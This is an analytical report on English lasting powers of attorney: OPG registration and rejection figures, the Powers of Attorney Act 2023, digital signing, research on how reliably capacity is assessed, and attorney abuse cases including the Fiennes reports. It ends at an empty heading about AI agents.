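The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) received 1,589,500 applications to register lasting and enduring powers of attorney in the year to March 2026, according to its annual report. Its 2023–24 report gives 1.37 million for that year and one million for the year before. The consumer organisation Which? reports 670,739 applications in 2020 and 1,490,215 in 2024. The 2024 figure falls between the OPG's totals for 2023–24 and 2025–26, so it very likely does count applications. That alone does not rule out a count of registrations, because the OPG was clearing a backlog at the time and may have registered about as many powers as it received.

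Each application is for one document, so a donor who makes both types of LPA is counted twice. For the same reason, the number of donors must be well below the 10,620,245 LPAs and EPAs on the register at the end of March 2026. The number of powers still in use may be lower again, because the regulations let the OPG keep entries for cancelled ones.

Registering and sending out a lasting power of attorney (LPA) took an average of 45 working days in 2025–26, against a target of 40 and an average of 49 the year before. The compulsory four-week wait accounts for 20 of those days, and hiring more staff could not shorten it. The Office of the Public Guardian reported in its *OPG annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* that it had cleared its backlog of LPAs, so most of the remaining delay is probably ordinary processing.

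Each LPA costs £92 to register. The government announcement *Changes to lasting power of attorney fees* (2025) raised the fee from £82 for applications arriving from 17 November 2025, and said the new fee should better cover the OPG's costs. A donor who makes both types pays £184, unless her finances entitle her to a reduction or an exemption. If the OPG returns an application as invalid, the applicant can reapply within three months for a lower fee, which Today's Wills and Probate gives as £46.

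Professional Paraplanner's *Tens of thousands of lasting power of attorneys rejected every year* (2026) reports figures that the OPG released in response to a Freedom of Information request. The OPG rejected 48,945 applications in 2024–25 and, provisionally, 39,781 in 2025–26. The 2025–26 figure is about 2.5 per cent of the applications received that year, but this is only a rough rate because the OPG may have received some of the rejected forms the year before, and a corrected form may count as a new application.

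The rejection rate of 2.5 per cent mostly reflects faults that OPG staff can see, so it does not mean that the other 97.5 per cent of LPAs are sound. A rejection can be much more serious for the donor than a second fee, because a woman who signed in the wrong place may find out weeks later, when she no longer has the capacity to sign again.

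## Moving the process online

An online form could catch a misplaced signature while the donor still had time to correct it. At present she can fill in the form online but must then print it, according to the government page *Make a lasting power of attorney*. Everyone must sign the same original, and nobody may use a digital signature.

The paper process produces many mistakes. In 2019–20 about 15 per cent of LPAs, or 140,000, contained errors, many of them in signing and witnessing, according to Legal Futures' *Digital LPAs to be registered in two weeks under reform plan*. The OPG now rejects a far smaller share, presumably because its staff can settle many errors by letter. In 2019–20 it also received 19 million sheets of paper and posted out about as many. The OPG knows little about the people who sign these forms. Its staff never meet the donor, and they have to trust that the witness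 is a real person who was in the room.

The Ministry of Justice opened its consultation, *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney*, in July 2021 and published its response under the same title in May 2022. Of the 313 replies, 123 came from members of the public and most of the rest from lawyers and other professionals. A campaign made up mostly of solicitors sent 37 nearly identical answers. The figures therefore reflect the views of people with an existing interest in LPAs, and donors in general might have answered differently.

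| Proposal | In favour | Against | All answers | The ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the witness | 57 | 198 | 289 | Reject |
| Let the witness watch by video | 70 | 167 | 286 | Leave out of its next steps |
| Replace the witness with a digital equivalent | 75 | 127 | 282 | Investigate further |
| Apply the same fixed checks, including identity, to every LPA | 209 | 39 | 289 | Adopt |
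| Let OPG staff weigh the results of the checks | 76 | 144 | 282 | Reject |
| Send all objections to the OPG | 225 | 19 | 281 | Adopt |
| Send only factual objections to the OPG | 67 | 113 | 252 | Reject |

### The witness and the certificate provider

The ministry had hoped to replace the witness with a digital record of the signing. More respondents opposed this than supported it, but much of the gap came from the campaign, whose 37 answers were all negative. Without them, the count is 90 against and 75 in favour. Members of the public favoured the idea by 40 to 24. Many respondents said they could not judge it without knowing how it would work, which was fair, because the ministry did not yet know either.

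Abolishing the witness was the least popular option, mainly because respondents feared more fraud and coercion. The Court of Protection Bar Association gave some reason to doubt that witnesses prevent either. Its members said they had rarely known anyone ask an LPA witness for evidence in a dispute about validity, and that people more often asked the certificate provider. The ministry agreed that protection against pressure comes from the certificate provider, but wanted to keep some evidence that the donor had signed.

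Video witnessing had worked for emergency wills during the pandemic, but an LPA needs at least two more people to sign than a will does, and the ministry thought video might complicate the process further. Respondents also worried about coercion, since a camera pointed at the donor does not show anyone standing behind it.

Several respondents suggested combining the roles of witness and certificate provider. The Ministry of Justice called it "an oddity" that the provider gives an opinion on the donor's understanding at the moment of signing but does not have to be there. It undertook to investigate having the provider witness the donor's signature and speak with the donor at about the same time. Someone else would witness the attorneys' signatures, so that the provider would be connected only with the donor.

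This change would probably end most remote certification, because a provider who had to witness the signature would have to be in the room unless the ministry returned to video witnessing. It would have ruled out X's phone call in *TA*. It would also rule out an old friend who had moved to Spain and could not travel, even if she was willing to question the donor thoroughly by phone.

The ministry also promised clearer guidance for certificate providers and a way for them to report concerns directly to the OPG. It was considering set questions, with a way to record the provider's assessment. It refused to require that providers be professionals, because solicitors and GPs may charge and a close friend may be better placed to notice pressure.

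### Identity checks

Of the 283 people who answered the question on identity checks, 88 per cent wanted the OPG to check the donor, 82 per cent the attorney and 65 per cent the certificate provider. The ministry decided on checks for the donor and the certificate provider, and left checks on the attorney for further consideration. It reasoned that banks and conveyancers already check the attorney's identity when he tries to use the power.

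Checking Joan's identity but not her attorney's makes some sense, even though the attorney will control the money. A thief could impersonate Joan and appoint himself as her attorney under his own name. Checking Joan's identity would stop him, whereas a check on the attorney would find nothing wrong.

Some respondents also wanted criminal record checks on attorneys. The ministry refused because the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a donor's right to choose someone others think unsuitable. This argument does not apply to certificate providers, who are there to protect the donor. In *Re AR, HR and MH*, an identity check would have confirmed Robert Cornford's identity but would not by itself have revealed the conviction he received under his earlier name.

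### Objections

The ministry decided that the OPG should receive every objection, that anyone should be able to object, and that the OPG should have a clear power to refer cases to the court. It kept the waiting period but did not settle its length. It had suggested two weeks because people would also be able to object while the donor was preparing the LPA, which takes six months on average.

The ministry was also considering letting bodies such as councils and the police register a concern about a vulnerable person before that person had started an LPA. But it admitted that some abusive LPAs would get through any objection process, because the evidence often emerges only after registration.

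### The Powers of Attorney Act 2023

Stephen Metcalfe MP introduced the bill that followed, with government support, and it received royal assent on 18 September 2023. Most of UK Parliament's *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* (2023) is a Schedule that rewrites the registration rules in the 2005 Act.

Under paragraph 2 of the Schedule, only the donor can apply for registration, so attorneys lose their current right to apply. Blake Morgan's *The modernisation of lasting powers of attorney* reports a complaint that the Act lets attorneys go on registering LPAs, but that is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2. The donor may also send in a document that does not yet meet all the signing requirements. Paragraph 3 then requires the OPG to take the steps set out in regulations to correct the signing. An online service could accept Joan's application on Monday and ask David for his signature on Tuesday.

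Paragraph 4 requires the OPG to notify the donor, the attorneys and the people the donor named once it has an application and a document that appears to be in order. At present the applicant must notify the named people. A son could then no longer keep his sister uninformed by failing to post a letter. Under paragraph 5 the donor can ask the OPG not to notify someone she named, but the OPG must be satisfied that "special circumstances" justify it.

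Paragraph 6 lets regulations require identity checks on anyone named in the document or taking part in the application. The Act itself does not require any identity checks. If someone fails a check required by the regulations, the OPG cannot register the LPA unless the court directs it to.

Paragraph 7 changes who has to go to court over an objection. If Helen thought David had bullied their mother into signing, she could write to the OPG instead of applying to the court herself. The OPG could then register the LPA only if it was satisfied that no evidence reasonably supported her objection, or if Joan or David persuaded the court to order registration. Regulations will specify which grounds count.

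Helen could object even if Joan had not named her. Her objection would have this effect if she made it after Joan first told the OPG that she intended to apply and before the OPG decided the application. A warning that a council sent before that period would not have the same force. The OPG would not have to tell Helen about the LPA if Joan had not named her, so the wider right helps only relatives who find out another way.

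The Schedule also abolishes the donor's own right to object. Since only the donor could apply, she would presumably just withdraw her application if she changed her mind. But suppose David applied through Joan's account without telling her. The OPG would still have to notify her, and an application she never made would not satisfy the Act. However, she might have to convince the OPG that she hadn't made it, whereas today she can object without proving anything.

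Paragraph 8 provides for LPAs in electronic form. The entry on the register will be sufficient proof of such an LPA's contents throughout the United Kingdom, so no paper original will be needed. The entry will not prove that the LPA is valid, just as an official copy does not today.

Section 2, which is separate from the Schedule, adds chartered legal executives to the people who can certify a copy of a power of attorney. These are lawyers whom the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives authorises to practise. Certifying a copy means confirming that it matches the original, and is unrelated to the certificate provider's opinion.

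### What is in force

As far as the public record shows, donors are still making LPAs under the old rules as of December 2026. Section 2 of the 2023 Act took effect on 18 November 2023, but the Schedule takes effect only when the Lord Chancellor makes regulations. The official text of the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026 gave no start date for any part of the Schedule, and the Lord Chancellor does not appear to have made any regulations since. In November 2026 Hunters Law still described the existing signing order as the law.

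Some law firms have said otherwise. Martin Searle Solicitors' *FAQs* states that the Act came into force in November 2023, but only section 2 did. A donor relying on this might think that attorneys had already lost the right to apply, or that the OPG was now checking identities.

The new service has also taken longer than expected. The government's announcement, *Step forward to online lasting powers of attorney* (2023), said the OPG was developing it and would need to test it extensively. Almost two years later, Willans' *Digital lasting powers of attorney* reported that the OPG was still testing it and had announced no launch date. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton, in *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, expected the rest of the Act to start in early 2026, but the official text in May does not confirm that it did.

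Money may be part of the reason. Today's Wills and Probate's *Digital reform of lasting powers of attorney* reports, from a Freedom of Information request, that the June 2025 Spending Review allocated nothing to putting LPAs online. The company that made the request sells help with LPAs, so it has an interest in the subject. This does not show that work had stopped, since the OPG is funded by fees and was never a candidate for that money. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton say that the recent fee increase was meant to help pay for the improvements.

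The two lawyers also expect donors to open an account through the government's One Login service and confirm each login with a second step. The donor, certificate provider and attorneys would complete separate forms, all within two years, and the donor would pay before the others signed. The provider would have to witness the donor's signature. They expect identity checks on the donor and the provider, whereas Anthony Collins' *Latest updates on lasting powers of attorney* (2025) includes attorneys too. The Act permits either approach, so the answer depends on the regulations.

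A second bill, the Powers of Attorney Bill of 2024–26, was before Parliament in June 2025 as a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. Resolver's *The Government is changing how Powers of Attorney work* explains that it could place new duties on banks, care homes and attorneys. Attorneys often complain that banks and care providers misunderstand registered LPAs or put obstacles in their way, and the 2023 Act does little about this. But most private members' bills never become law, so this one is not a sound basis for planning unless it passes.

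### What a digital check can prove

Singapore already lets donors and certificate providers sign digitally. AskGov's *What has changed in the LPA digital signing process from August 2026?* describes the process in use since then, in which each of them scans a code to log in, reviews the LPA, marks the required section as reviewed, and scans again to sign. A system like this can reliably record who logged in and when they signed, but not whether the donor understood what was on the screen.

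| Digital check | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's identity | The donor is a real person and the application is in her name | Someone else may be telling her what to enter |
| Certificate provider's identity | The provider is who they claim to be | They may be incompetent or dishonest, or may not have asked her anything |
| Completeness of the form | No required box is empty | The donor may not know what the entries mean |
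| Time of each signature | People used their accounts in the right order | Somebody else may have been using an account |
| A box marked "reviewed" | Someone reached that page and ticked the box | Nobody may have read it |

The checks on completeness and signing order are the easiest to automate and would do the most to reduce rejected forms. They would also have prevented one of the faults in *Re AR, HR and MH*. Cornford's "Do Not Date" stickers would have had no effect if the service had recorded the time of each signature automatically and had not opened the attorneys' form until the provider had signed.

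Moving the process online would not have prevented the other faults. Cornford could have typed his generic answers into a website just as easily. X's certificate in *TA* would have passed every check in the table, because she was a real person and a real friend who signed a complete form.

The set questions the ministry was considering might protect the donor better than any of these automatic checks. If the form had asked X to record whom KA wanted as her attorneys, X would have had to ask her or make up an answer. A careless provider would probably ask. If a dishonest provider invented an answer, the court would have a specific false statement to test.

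### Donors without the internet, and donors with company

Some donors cannot use an online service at all. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government body, reviewed an early version of the online service in May 2022. Its *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney alpha assessment* (2022) passed the service overall but failed it on two of the fourteen points: solving "a whole problem" for users and making sure that everyone could use it. The team had not tested the whole service with disabled people or with people who need help with technology. Much of its research had been with people who were already applying online or trying to, though the team hoped to more than double the share of donors who applied online.

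Outside researchers found that about 70 per cent of disabled users were willing to verify their identity online. The CDDO pointed out that the survey was mostly online and covered adults of all ages, so the figure for older donors may well be lower. Asking for the fee near the start also seemed likely to put people off.

The government's main reply is that donors will still be able to use paper. The Ministry of Justice also promised a range of ways to prove identity, perhaps including an interview with someone who can vouch for the donor. These options should prevent outright exclusion if the paper route stays as quick and cheap as the online one. If the paper route becomes slow, a donor without a smartphone may leave the application to whichever relative has one.

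That relative may be the attorney. Blake Morgan warn that an attorney could lead a vulnerable donor through an easy online process without her understanding what it meant. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton add that the attorney might control an account that the donor cannot monitor. Relatives fill in paper forms too, as David did for Joan, but an account gives them more control. If David set it up with his own phone and email address, he would receive the login codes and perhaps the OPG's notice to Joan, so she might never learn that there was anything to withdraw.

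The ministry's best answer to this is to require the certificate provider to be there when the donor signs, but that would help only if David left the room. The ministry does not say in its response that the provider must see the donor alone, and if they could all use one tablet at the kitchen table, they would be tempted to do everything together. The OPG could reduce the risk by sending its notice to the donor by post as well as by email, although David might open the letter too.

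### Losing capacity before applying

The new rule on applications creates another risk for donors who delay. Suppose Joan, Anne and David have all signed, but Joan leaves the form in a drawer and has a severe stroke before applying to register it. Today David can apply himself. Under the 2023 Act he could not, so the LPA would never exist and Joan would probably need a deputy. If David had her login details, he might be tempted to apply in her name, perhaps with good intentions, but the application would not be hers.

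The ministry preferred to send every LPA for registration as soon as people had signed it, so that errors would be found while the donor could still correct them. Of the 279 people who answered, 188 said they would not delay registration anyway. Another 79 said they would delay, by far the most common reason being that they might want to change the LPA first. The ministry promised to consider both systems, and the Act does not require the donor to apply at any particular time.

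Applying early, as in the design that Ridley-Hughes and Hayton describe, would narrow the gap but not close it, because a donor can lose capacity during the months she spends preparing. People who have already signed paper LPAs but not registered them would need the protection of a special rule, which section 3 allows the Lord Chancellor to make. Until there is one, their safest course is to register now.

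### The failed amendment on capacity

The Law Society told the 2021 consultation that the existing position, in which the certificate covers the donor's understanding but not her capacity, "is wrong and should be corrected". It proposed that certificate providers assess capacity, and declare that they understand their role and might have to give evidence in court. The ministry agreed that a provider must ask questions and cannot simply rely on the presumption of capacity, the conclusion Lieven J reached in *TA* the following year. But the ministry refused to add an assessment of capacity, because a provider who finds that the donor does not understand the LPA can already decline to sign.

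In 2023 an attempt to use the new Act to make the certificate cover the donor's capacity failed. The Law Society's *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* still criticises the Act for leaving unclear whether the certificate must do so.

The ministry's reply doesn't cover a donor who understands the LPA but cannot use or weigh what she knows, like the woman whose dementia stops her connecting her son's past thefts with her decision to appoint him. Anne could truthfully certify that this woman understood the purpose and scope of her LPA. Anne must also certify that nothing else would prevent the LPA from being created. That third part of the certificate probably ought to stop her from signing, but a neighbour could easily miss this.

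The amendment would have drawn her attention to it. It might also have deterred careful friends, who could think that certifying "capacity" requires medical training. Their donors would then have had to pay a doctor. The set questions could deal with much of the problem without using the word. A provider who had to ask why the donor trusted this attorney, and what the donor would lose if that trust were misplaced, would have a fair chance of noticing that the woman could not connect the two.

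## How often the safeguards fail, and what they catch

An LPA can go wrong in two ways. The donor may have lacked capacity, misunderstood the document or signed under pressure, in which case she should never have made the grant. Or she may have understood the LPA and chosen freely, but the attorney later abused it. Better questions for certificate providers would help only with the first problem, because the certificate doesn't address the second.

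*Re Buckley* (2013), decided by Senior Judge Lush, is an example of the second. Miss Buckley had appointed her niece as her attorney for property and financial affairs, and the OPG had registered the LPA. The niece put some of her aunt's money into her own reptile-breeding business. The Public Guardian took the case to the Court of Protection, where Lush revoked the LPA because of how the niece had used the money. He rejected the common beliefs that attorneys may do as they like with the donor's funds and that they may do whatever the donor could have done. An attorney who wants to invest the donor's money in her own business has to ask the court first. A certificate provider could have questioned Miss Buckley thoroughly and still not learned how her niece would later invest her savings.

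Bad grants and theft by attorneys overlap. A son who frightens his mother into appointing him probably means to use the power for himself, so a certificate provider who refuses to sign may prevent a theft as well as a bad grant. But an attorney may be honest even if the donor misunderstood her LPA, and may steal from her even if she understood it fully.

### What the OPG's figures count

The Office of the Public Guardian publishes combined figures for concerns about attorneys and deputies.

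| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 11,266 | 13,183 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,823 | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,959 | 2,982 |
| Closed investigations that led to court action | 11% | 13% |
| Average time to conclude an investigation | 138 working days | 198 working days |
| Court applications from investigations and supervision | 509 | 431 |

The latest figures amount to about one concern for every 800 of the 10.6 million powers on the register, one investigation for every 2,900 and one court application for every 24,600. These ratios don't measure the rate of abuse. Some of the cases counted involve deputies, and the register includes powers that no attorney has started to use, for donors who can still watch their own bank accounts. The rate among powers in active use must be higher, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

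A concern enters the figures only if somebody notices a problem and reports it. A donor with advanced dementia is unlikely to do so, and an attorney may have kept away the relatives who might. Some abuse also comes to light too late, because the OPG's oversight ends when the donor dies, which is often when an executor first reads the bank statements. However, many reported concerns turn out to involve no abuse. The OPG describes a care home that served an eviction notice because the donor's fees were unpaid. Her attorneys had not taken any money, but they let the bills pile up because they were overwhelmed by deciding whether to sell her house.

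In 2025–26 the OPG sent 72 per cent of concerns to other services and took no further action after 82 per cent of the investigations it closed. The 82 per cent includes both cases in which the investigation itself resolved the problem and cases with no evidence of a problem. The OPG does not separate the two, so the figure does not show how many were false alarms.

The totals also change when the OPG changes its procedures. It opened an online service for raising concerns in October 2025, which may explain part of that year's 17 per cent rise in concerns. It now writes to attorneys about unpaid care fees before it considers a full investigation. When several cases involve the same person, it files a few test cases and holds the rest, which lowers the count of court applications. It did this when it challenged Robert Cornford's certificates. It has also begun to seek agreement before going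 to court, and in 33 cases it then no longer needed to apply, sometimes because the attorney had stepped down.

Older figures show the same difficulty. *Financial abuse on the rise* (Caldwell, 2019) reported that the OPG made 721 applications to censure or remove attorneys in 2018–19, up from 465 the year before. Applications have since fallen by about two-fifths, while the register has grown by millions. This is much more likely to reflect a change in what the OPG counts and when it goes to court than a fall in abuse. Peter King, a solicitor whose firm obtained the 2018–19 data, called the numbers "likely just the tip of the iceberg" because misconduct by attorneys is so hard to detect. He may be right, but figures for reported cases cannot show how much goes unreported, and his firm stands to gain from worried clients.

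Investigations that find abuse can find it late. The OPG describes a donor whose attorneys had made large gifts from her money and neglected her care. By the end of the investigation she was in debt and had suffered serious injuries. The council had raised the concern, but the attorneys would not produce accounts, so the OPG had to get the evidence from banks. The court revoked both LPAs and appointed a deputy. In 2025–26 investigations took an average of 198 working days, nearly three times the target of 70. Cases that then went to court without prior agreement took another 161 working days on average to reach a final order. The two averages add up to about 17 months, though they come from different groups of cases.

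None of these figures shows what the certificate prevents. Every LPA must have one, so there are no LPAs without certificates to compare. EPAs had none, but they covered only money, and donors made the last of them in 2007. Any difference in abuse between the two could come from the donors' ages, the later registration of EPAs or the wider use of LPAs. There is also no record of the bad grants that certificates prevent. If Anne had refused to sign for Joan, she would have had no duty to tell the OPG.

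The OPG could estimate how many flawed grants get past certificate providers by having trained assessors interview a random sample of donors within days of signing. To learn how many the providers stop, it would also need records of refusals.

### How consistently clinicians judge capacity

The nearest substitute for direct evidence about certificate providers is research on doctors, who ought to be better than a neighbour at judging capacity. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) recruited five experienced physicians from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology. Each watched videotapes of 45 older people, 16 healthy and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease, taking the same standard interview, and judged whether each person could consent to medical treatment without knowing who had a diagnosis.

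They agreed on 98 per cent of their judgements about the healthy people but only 56 per cent of those about the patients. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa, a statistic that allows for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. For the patients it was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample this small.

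In their next study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, Marson and colleagues (2000) asked five physicians to apply five specific legal standards to each interview before giving their own opinion. The 31 participants included 21 people with Alzheimer's disease, and agreement about those patients' overall competency rose to 76 per cent, with a kappa of 0.48. The physicians agreed most often (84 per cent) on whether a patient had expressed a choice, and least often (67 per cent) on whether the patient appreciated its consequences. The standard of appreciating consequences is close to the English requirement to use or weigh information.

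Knowing the legal test probably helped, but the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Eleven of the patients in the later study had moderate rather than mild disease, and severe impairment may be easier to agree about.

Later studies differ considerably on how reliable capacity assessments are. In *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues had a panel of experts judge the same interview transcripts from 40 patients on general medical wards. The mean kappa was 0.76, which is high. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (2007), a systematic review of 37 papers, also concluded that clinicians can assess capacity reliably. But when five experienced psychiatrists watched 555 interviews with 188 people with Alzheimer's disease, their group kappas were only 0.40 to 0.45. One of the decisions in those interviews was whom to appoint as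 a proxy for choices about research, which is closer to making an LPA than consenting to an operation is.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because how often assessors agree depends heavily on who the patients are. A general ward contains many people who plainly have capacity and some who plainly lack it. In the study of 40 patients, those who divided the experts had test scores between those of the patients the experts agreed had capacity and those they agreed lacked it. People with early dementia are often in that middle range, and so are the LPA donors for whom a careful certificate matters most. Almost anyone would correctly judge the capacity of a healthy donor of 50.

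The task in these studies was also easier than a certificate provider's. The people assessing capacity all saw or read an interview that somebody else had conducted properly, so the research measures how they interpret answers, not whether they would have asked the questions. X, who certified KA's LPAs in *TA*, failed to ask the necessary questions.

Doctors can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Accuracy has to be measured against some standard, usually the opinion of a more specialised doctor. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared judgements about 195 patients on a Swiss medical ward. Of these, 38 were plainly incapable because they were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist judged 14 of the other 157 incapable.

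Experienced clinicians on the ward identified eight of the 14 patients (57.1 per cent) whom the psychiatrist thought incapable. They agreed with the psychiatrist about 96.5 per cent of the patients who had capacity. Fourteen patients is a very small sample, and the psychiatrist may have been wrong about some of them.

The type of error may also depend on the diagnosis. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory or thinking. If certificate providers share this tendency, they will refuse some donors who have capacity because of a diagnosis and pass others who lack it because they seem well.

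Professionals do not always apply the legal test either. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of hospital records, found the proper criteria recorded in fewer than 15 per cent of assessments. The clinicians may have used the right test without recording it, but a court reviewing the assessments years later would have had little evidence that they did.

### Detecting pressure, and research on certificate providers

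There is much less evidence about detecting coercion. *Experiences of assessing mental capacity in England and Wales* (Ariyo, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 611 professionals who assess capacity, half of them social workers. Just over 77 per cent were at least moderately concerned about undue influence, and many named older people and people with learning disabilities or dementia as most at risk. Most rated their own skill at assessing capacity highly.

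The survey measured how often professionals suspected pressure, not how often they were right. Solicitors suspected it most and doctors outside psychiatry least. Solicitors may encounter more pressure because they deal with wills and money, or they may notice more of it, or be more suspicious. Only eight solicitors took part, and the respondents were volunteers, so the difference may not hold among solicitors in general.

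Good studies of accuracy would be hard to do. A researcher can show five doctors the same videotape to see whether they agree, but can seldom find out for certain whether a son threatened his mother before filming began. Professionals have the same problem. A solicitor who misses coercion may never hear of it, so long experience may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

*Naidoo v Barton* (2023), a High Court case about wills, shows that undue influence can look ordinary. Dr and Mrs Naidoo made wills in 1998 leaving everything to one of their children, David Barton. He also held a power of attorney and had taken over the family's care home business. According to Mondaq's *Financial Abuse, Undue Influence, And The Lessons Of Naidoo v Barton*, his conduct looked from outside like that of a devoted son managing affairs his parents could no longer handle. The judge found undue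 influence after seeing how these steps fitted together over many years, but someone who met the parents for an hour in 1998 would have seen only one of the steps.

There is very little research on certificate providers. Most writing about them is guidance, commentary by law firms and reports of court cases, and none of it gives the share of flawed grants that certificate providers stop or miss. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia who are planning their future care, should provide some indirect evidence. Its researchers plan to compare dementia care managers' judgements with those of recognised experts on whether a person can make an advance directive, a document about future treatment. Care managers are trained, however, so even a good result would be weak evidence about neighbours who act as certificate providers.

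### A million imaginary grants

A hypothetical example shows why modest error rates matter. Suppose donors make 1,000,000 grants, of which 1 per cent are flawed, and certificate providers stop half of the flawed grants and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the sound ones.

| Invented figures | Flawed grants | Sound grants | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Refused | 5,000 | 19,800 | 24,800 |
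| Certified | 5,000 | 970,200 | 975,200 |

The providers stop 5,000 flawed grants, miss 5,000 and refuse 19,800 sound ones. About four refusals in five are mistakes, even though the providers correctly approve 98 per cent of sound grants, because sound grants are so much more common. The share of flawed grants falls from 1 per cent of all grants to about half of 1 per cent among approved grants.

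There are about four wrongful refusals for every flawed grant stopped, so the certificate does more good than harm only if a flawed grant is, on average, more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is plausible, since a donor may lose her house through a flawed grant, while a wrongful refusal may mean a week's delay and a solicitor's fee. But some flawed grants go to honest attorneys and do no damage, and some donors who are wrongly refused will lose capacity before they can try again, so their families will need a deputy.

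The result also depends on how common flawed grants are. If 5 per cent were flawed and the providers were just as accurate, they would stop 25,000 flawed grants and refuse 19,000 sound ones, so most refusals would be right. This kind of check therefore works best on donors who show some sign of risk, such as a recent diagnosis or a sudden change of attorney, though English law applies it to everyone.

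A refused donor can ask another certificate provider. If every refused donor tried once more and the error rates stayed the same, 396 of the 19,800 sound grants refused the first time would be refused again, and 2,500 of the 5,000 flawed ones would get through. In practice, the second provider's mistakes would resemble the first's, and a dishonest attorney would look for someone easier to satisfy. Refusals leave no record, so the second provider may never learn of the first refusal.

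Telling providers to be stricter would make them refuse more flawed grants but also more sound donors. Better questions might stop more flawed grants without turning away more sound donors, and the physicians' greater agreement in the second Marson study gives some reason to hope so. Neither change would reduce abuse of the 970,200 sound grants. If attorneys later abused 0.5 per cent of those, another invented figure, there would be 4,851 more cases, nearly as many as the flawed grants that the providers missed.

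### Lush's case for deputies

Denzil Lush, who decided *Re Buckley*, thought this second kind of failure so serious that he told BBC radio in August 2017, a year after retiring as Senior Judge, that he would never make an LPA himself. He objected that people outside the arrangement could see too little of what an attorney was doing, and said the resulting suspicion could do great damage to families. He preferred a deputy, who must give security against loss and account to the OPG every year. He also thought the government had promoted LPAs too enthusiastically and made deputyship sound worse than it was.

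Lush had spent two decades hearing cases about people who could not manage their own affairs. He knew unusually well how attorneys abuse their powers, but not how often, because families whose attorneys behave well seldom need a judge. His argument does not depend on the rate of abuse, because an annual account gives somebody a regular reason to look at the money, whereas the OPG usually looks at an attorney's conduct only after someone complains.

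Defenders of LPAs usually answer that the alternative, a court-appointed deputy, costs more and leaves the donor less choice. Hunters Law warn that appointing a deputy may take longer and be more expensive. The OPG then charges an assessment fee and an annual fee from the person's own funds, and professional deputies charge for their work as well. Until the court acts, there may be nobody with authority to pay the care home. Caldwell points out that the deputy will not necessarily be the person the donor would have chosen. A woman who trusts her niece more than her sons can be sure that her niece will act for her only if she appoints her in advance.

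Both replies have merit, but neither shows that attorneys should go unsupervised. A donor could choose her own attorney and still have the attorney file accounts. Supervision would be difficult, though, because there are so many powers. The OPG already took an average of 22 working days to review a deputy's annual report, against a target of 15, with about 66,500 cases under supervision at the end of March 2026. The register holds about 160 times as many powers. Supervising even one in ten of them would add about 16 times the current caseload, and donors would have to pay for it.

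A donor can arrange a smaller version herself. Joan could instruct David to send Helen a yearly account of her money, which would cost almost nothing and give Helen something to question. Weightmans' *Lasting Powers Of Attorney And The Limits Of Decision-making* (2026) suggests appointing more than one attorney and, in second marriages, pairing the spouse with a child or trusted friend. Joint attorneys can check each other, but they can also deadlock or be dishonest together.

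It is not known whether supervised deputies abuse their powers less often than attorneys do. The OPG's figures combine the two groups, and even separate figures could mislead, because supervision should uncover more of the abuse that happens. Deputies could therefore have a higher rate of detected abuse even if they abused their powers less often.

### The reports about Sir Ranulph Fiennes

In 2026 press reports about the explorer Sir Ranulph Fiennes drew wide attention to how attorneys use health and welfare LPAs. He is 82 and has Parkinson's disease, and his wife received a lasting power of attorney in 2024. According to VWV's *Sir Ranulph Fiennes And Protecting The Vulnerable* (2026), relatives allege that they have had only restricted contact with him and that he has stayed in several care homes under assumed names. In late November VWV said that his wife had not commented publicly and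 that the full facts were not known. Hunters Law said that the allegations remained undetermined and mentioned recent reports that his wife had allowed selected friends and relatives to visit.

The official findings are limited and partly second-hand. Mondaq's *Lasting Powers Of Attorney, Liberty And The Right Forum* cites a *Telegraph* report that Care Inspectorate Wales, which regulates care homes in Wales, found an unlawful deprivation of liberty because nobody had obtained the necessary authorisation. LBC's *Sir Ranulph Fiennes was 'kept in series of care homes illegally'* reports that the inspectorate declined to discuss an individual's care. Howes Percival's *When Protection Becomes Restriction* (2026) records that the police have said Sir Ranulph is receiving suitable care and there are no immediate safeguarding concerns.

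Even if the reported finding is accurate, it does not establish that his wife abused her power. LBC wrote that she had to make sure an authorisation was in place, but Weightmans and Mondaq say that is the responsibility of the care home and the local authority. An attorney cannot authorise a deprivation of liberty, even if she believes it is necessary. Mondaq adds that a missing authorisation does not by itself make the care contrary to the person's best interests. The law has also changed since the reported finding, which LBC dates to the start of the year. In June 2026 the Supreme Court replaced the test for a deprivation of liberty with a broader one that can take account of whether the person accepts or objects to the arrangements.

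The allegations concern how the LPA was used after 2024, which no certificate provider could have assessed when Fiennes made it. If they are true, relatives, friends and care home staff would be best placed to notice, but challenging an attorney can be expensive. His stepson set out to raise £55,000 for legal fees, according to LBC's *Ranulph Fiennes' stepson fundraising to end wife's power over his care*. Friends and relatives have also reportedly taken their concerns to the OPG. If so, its statistics will include those concerns whether an investigation supports the allegations or clears his wife.

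## How people give authority to AI agents today

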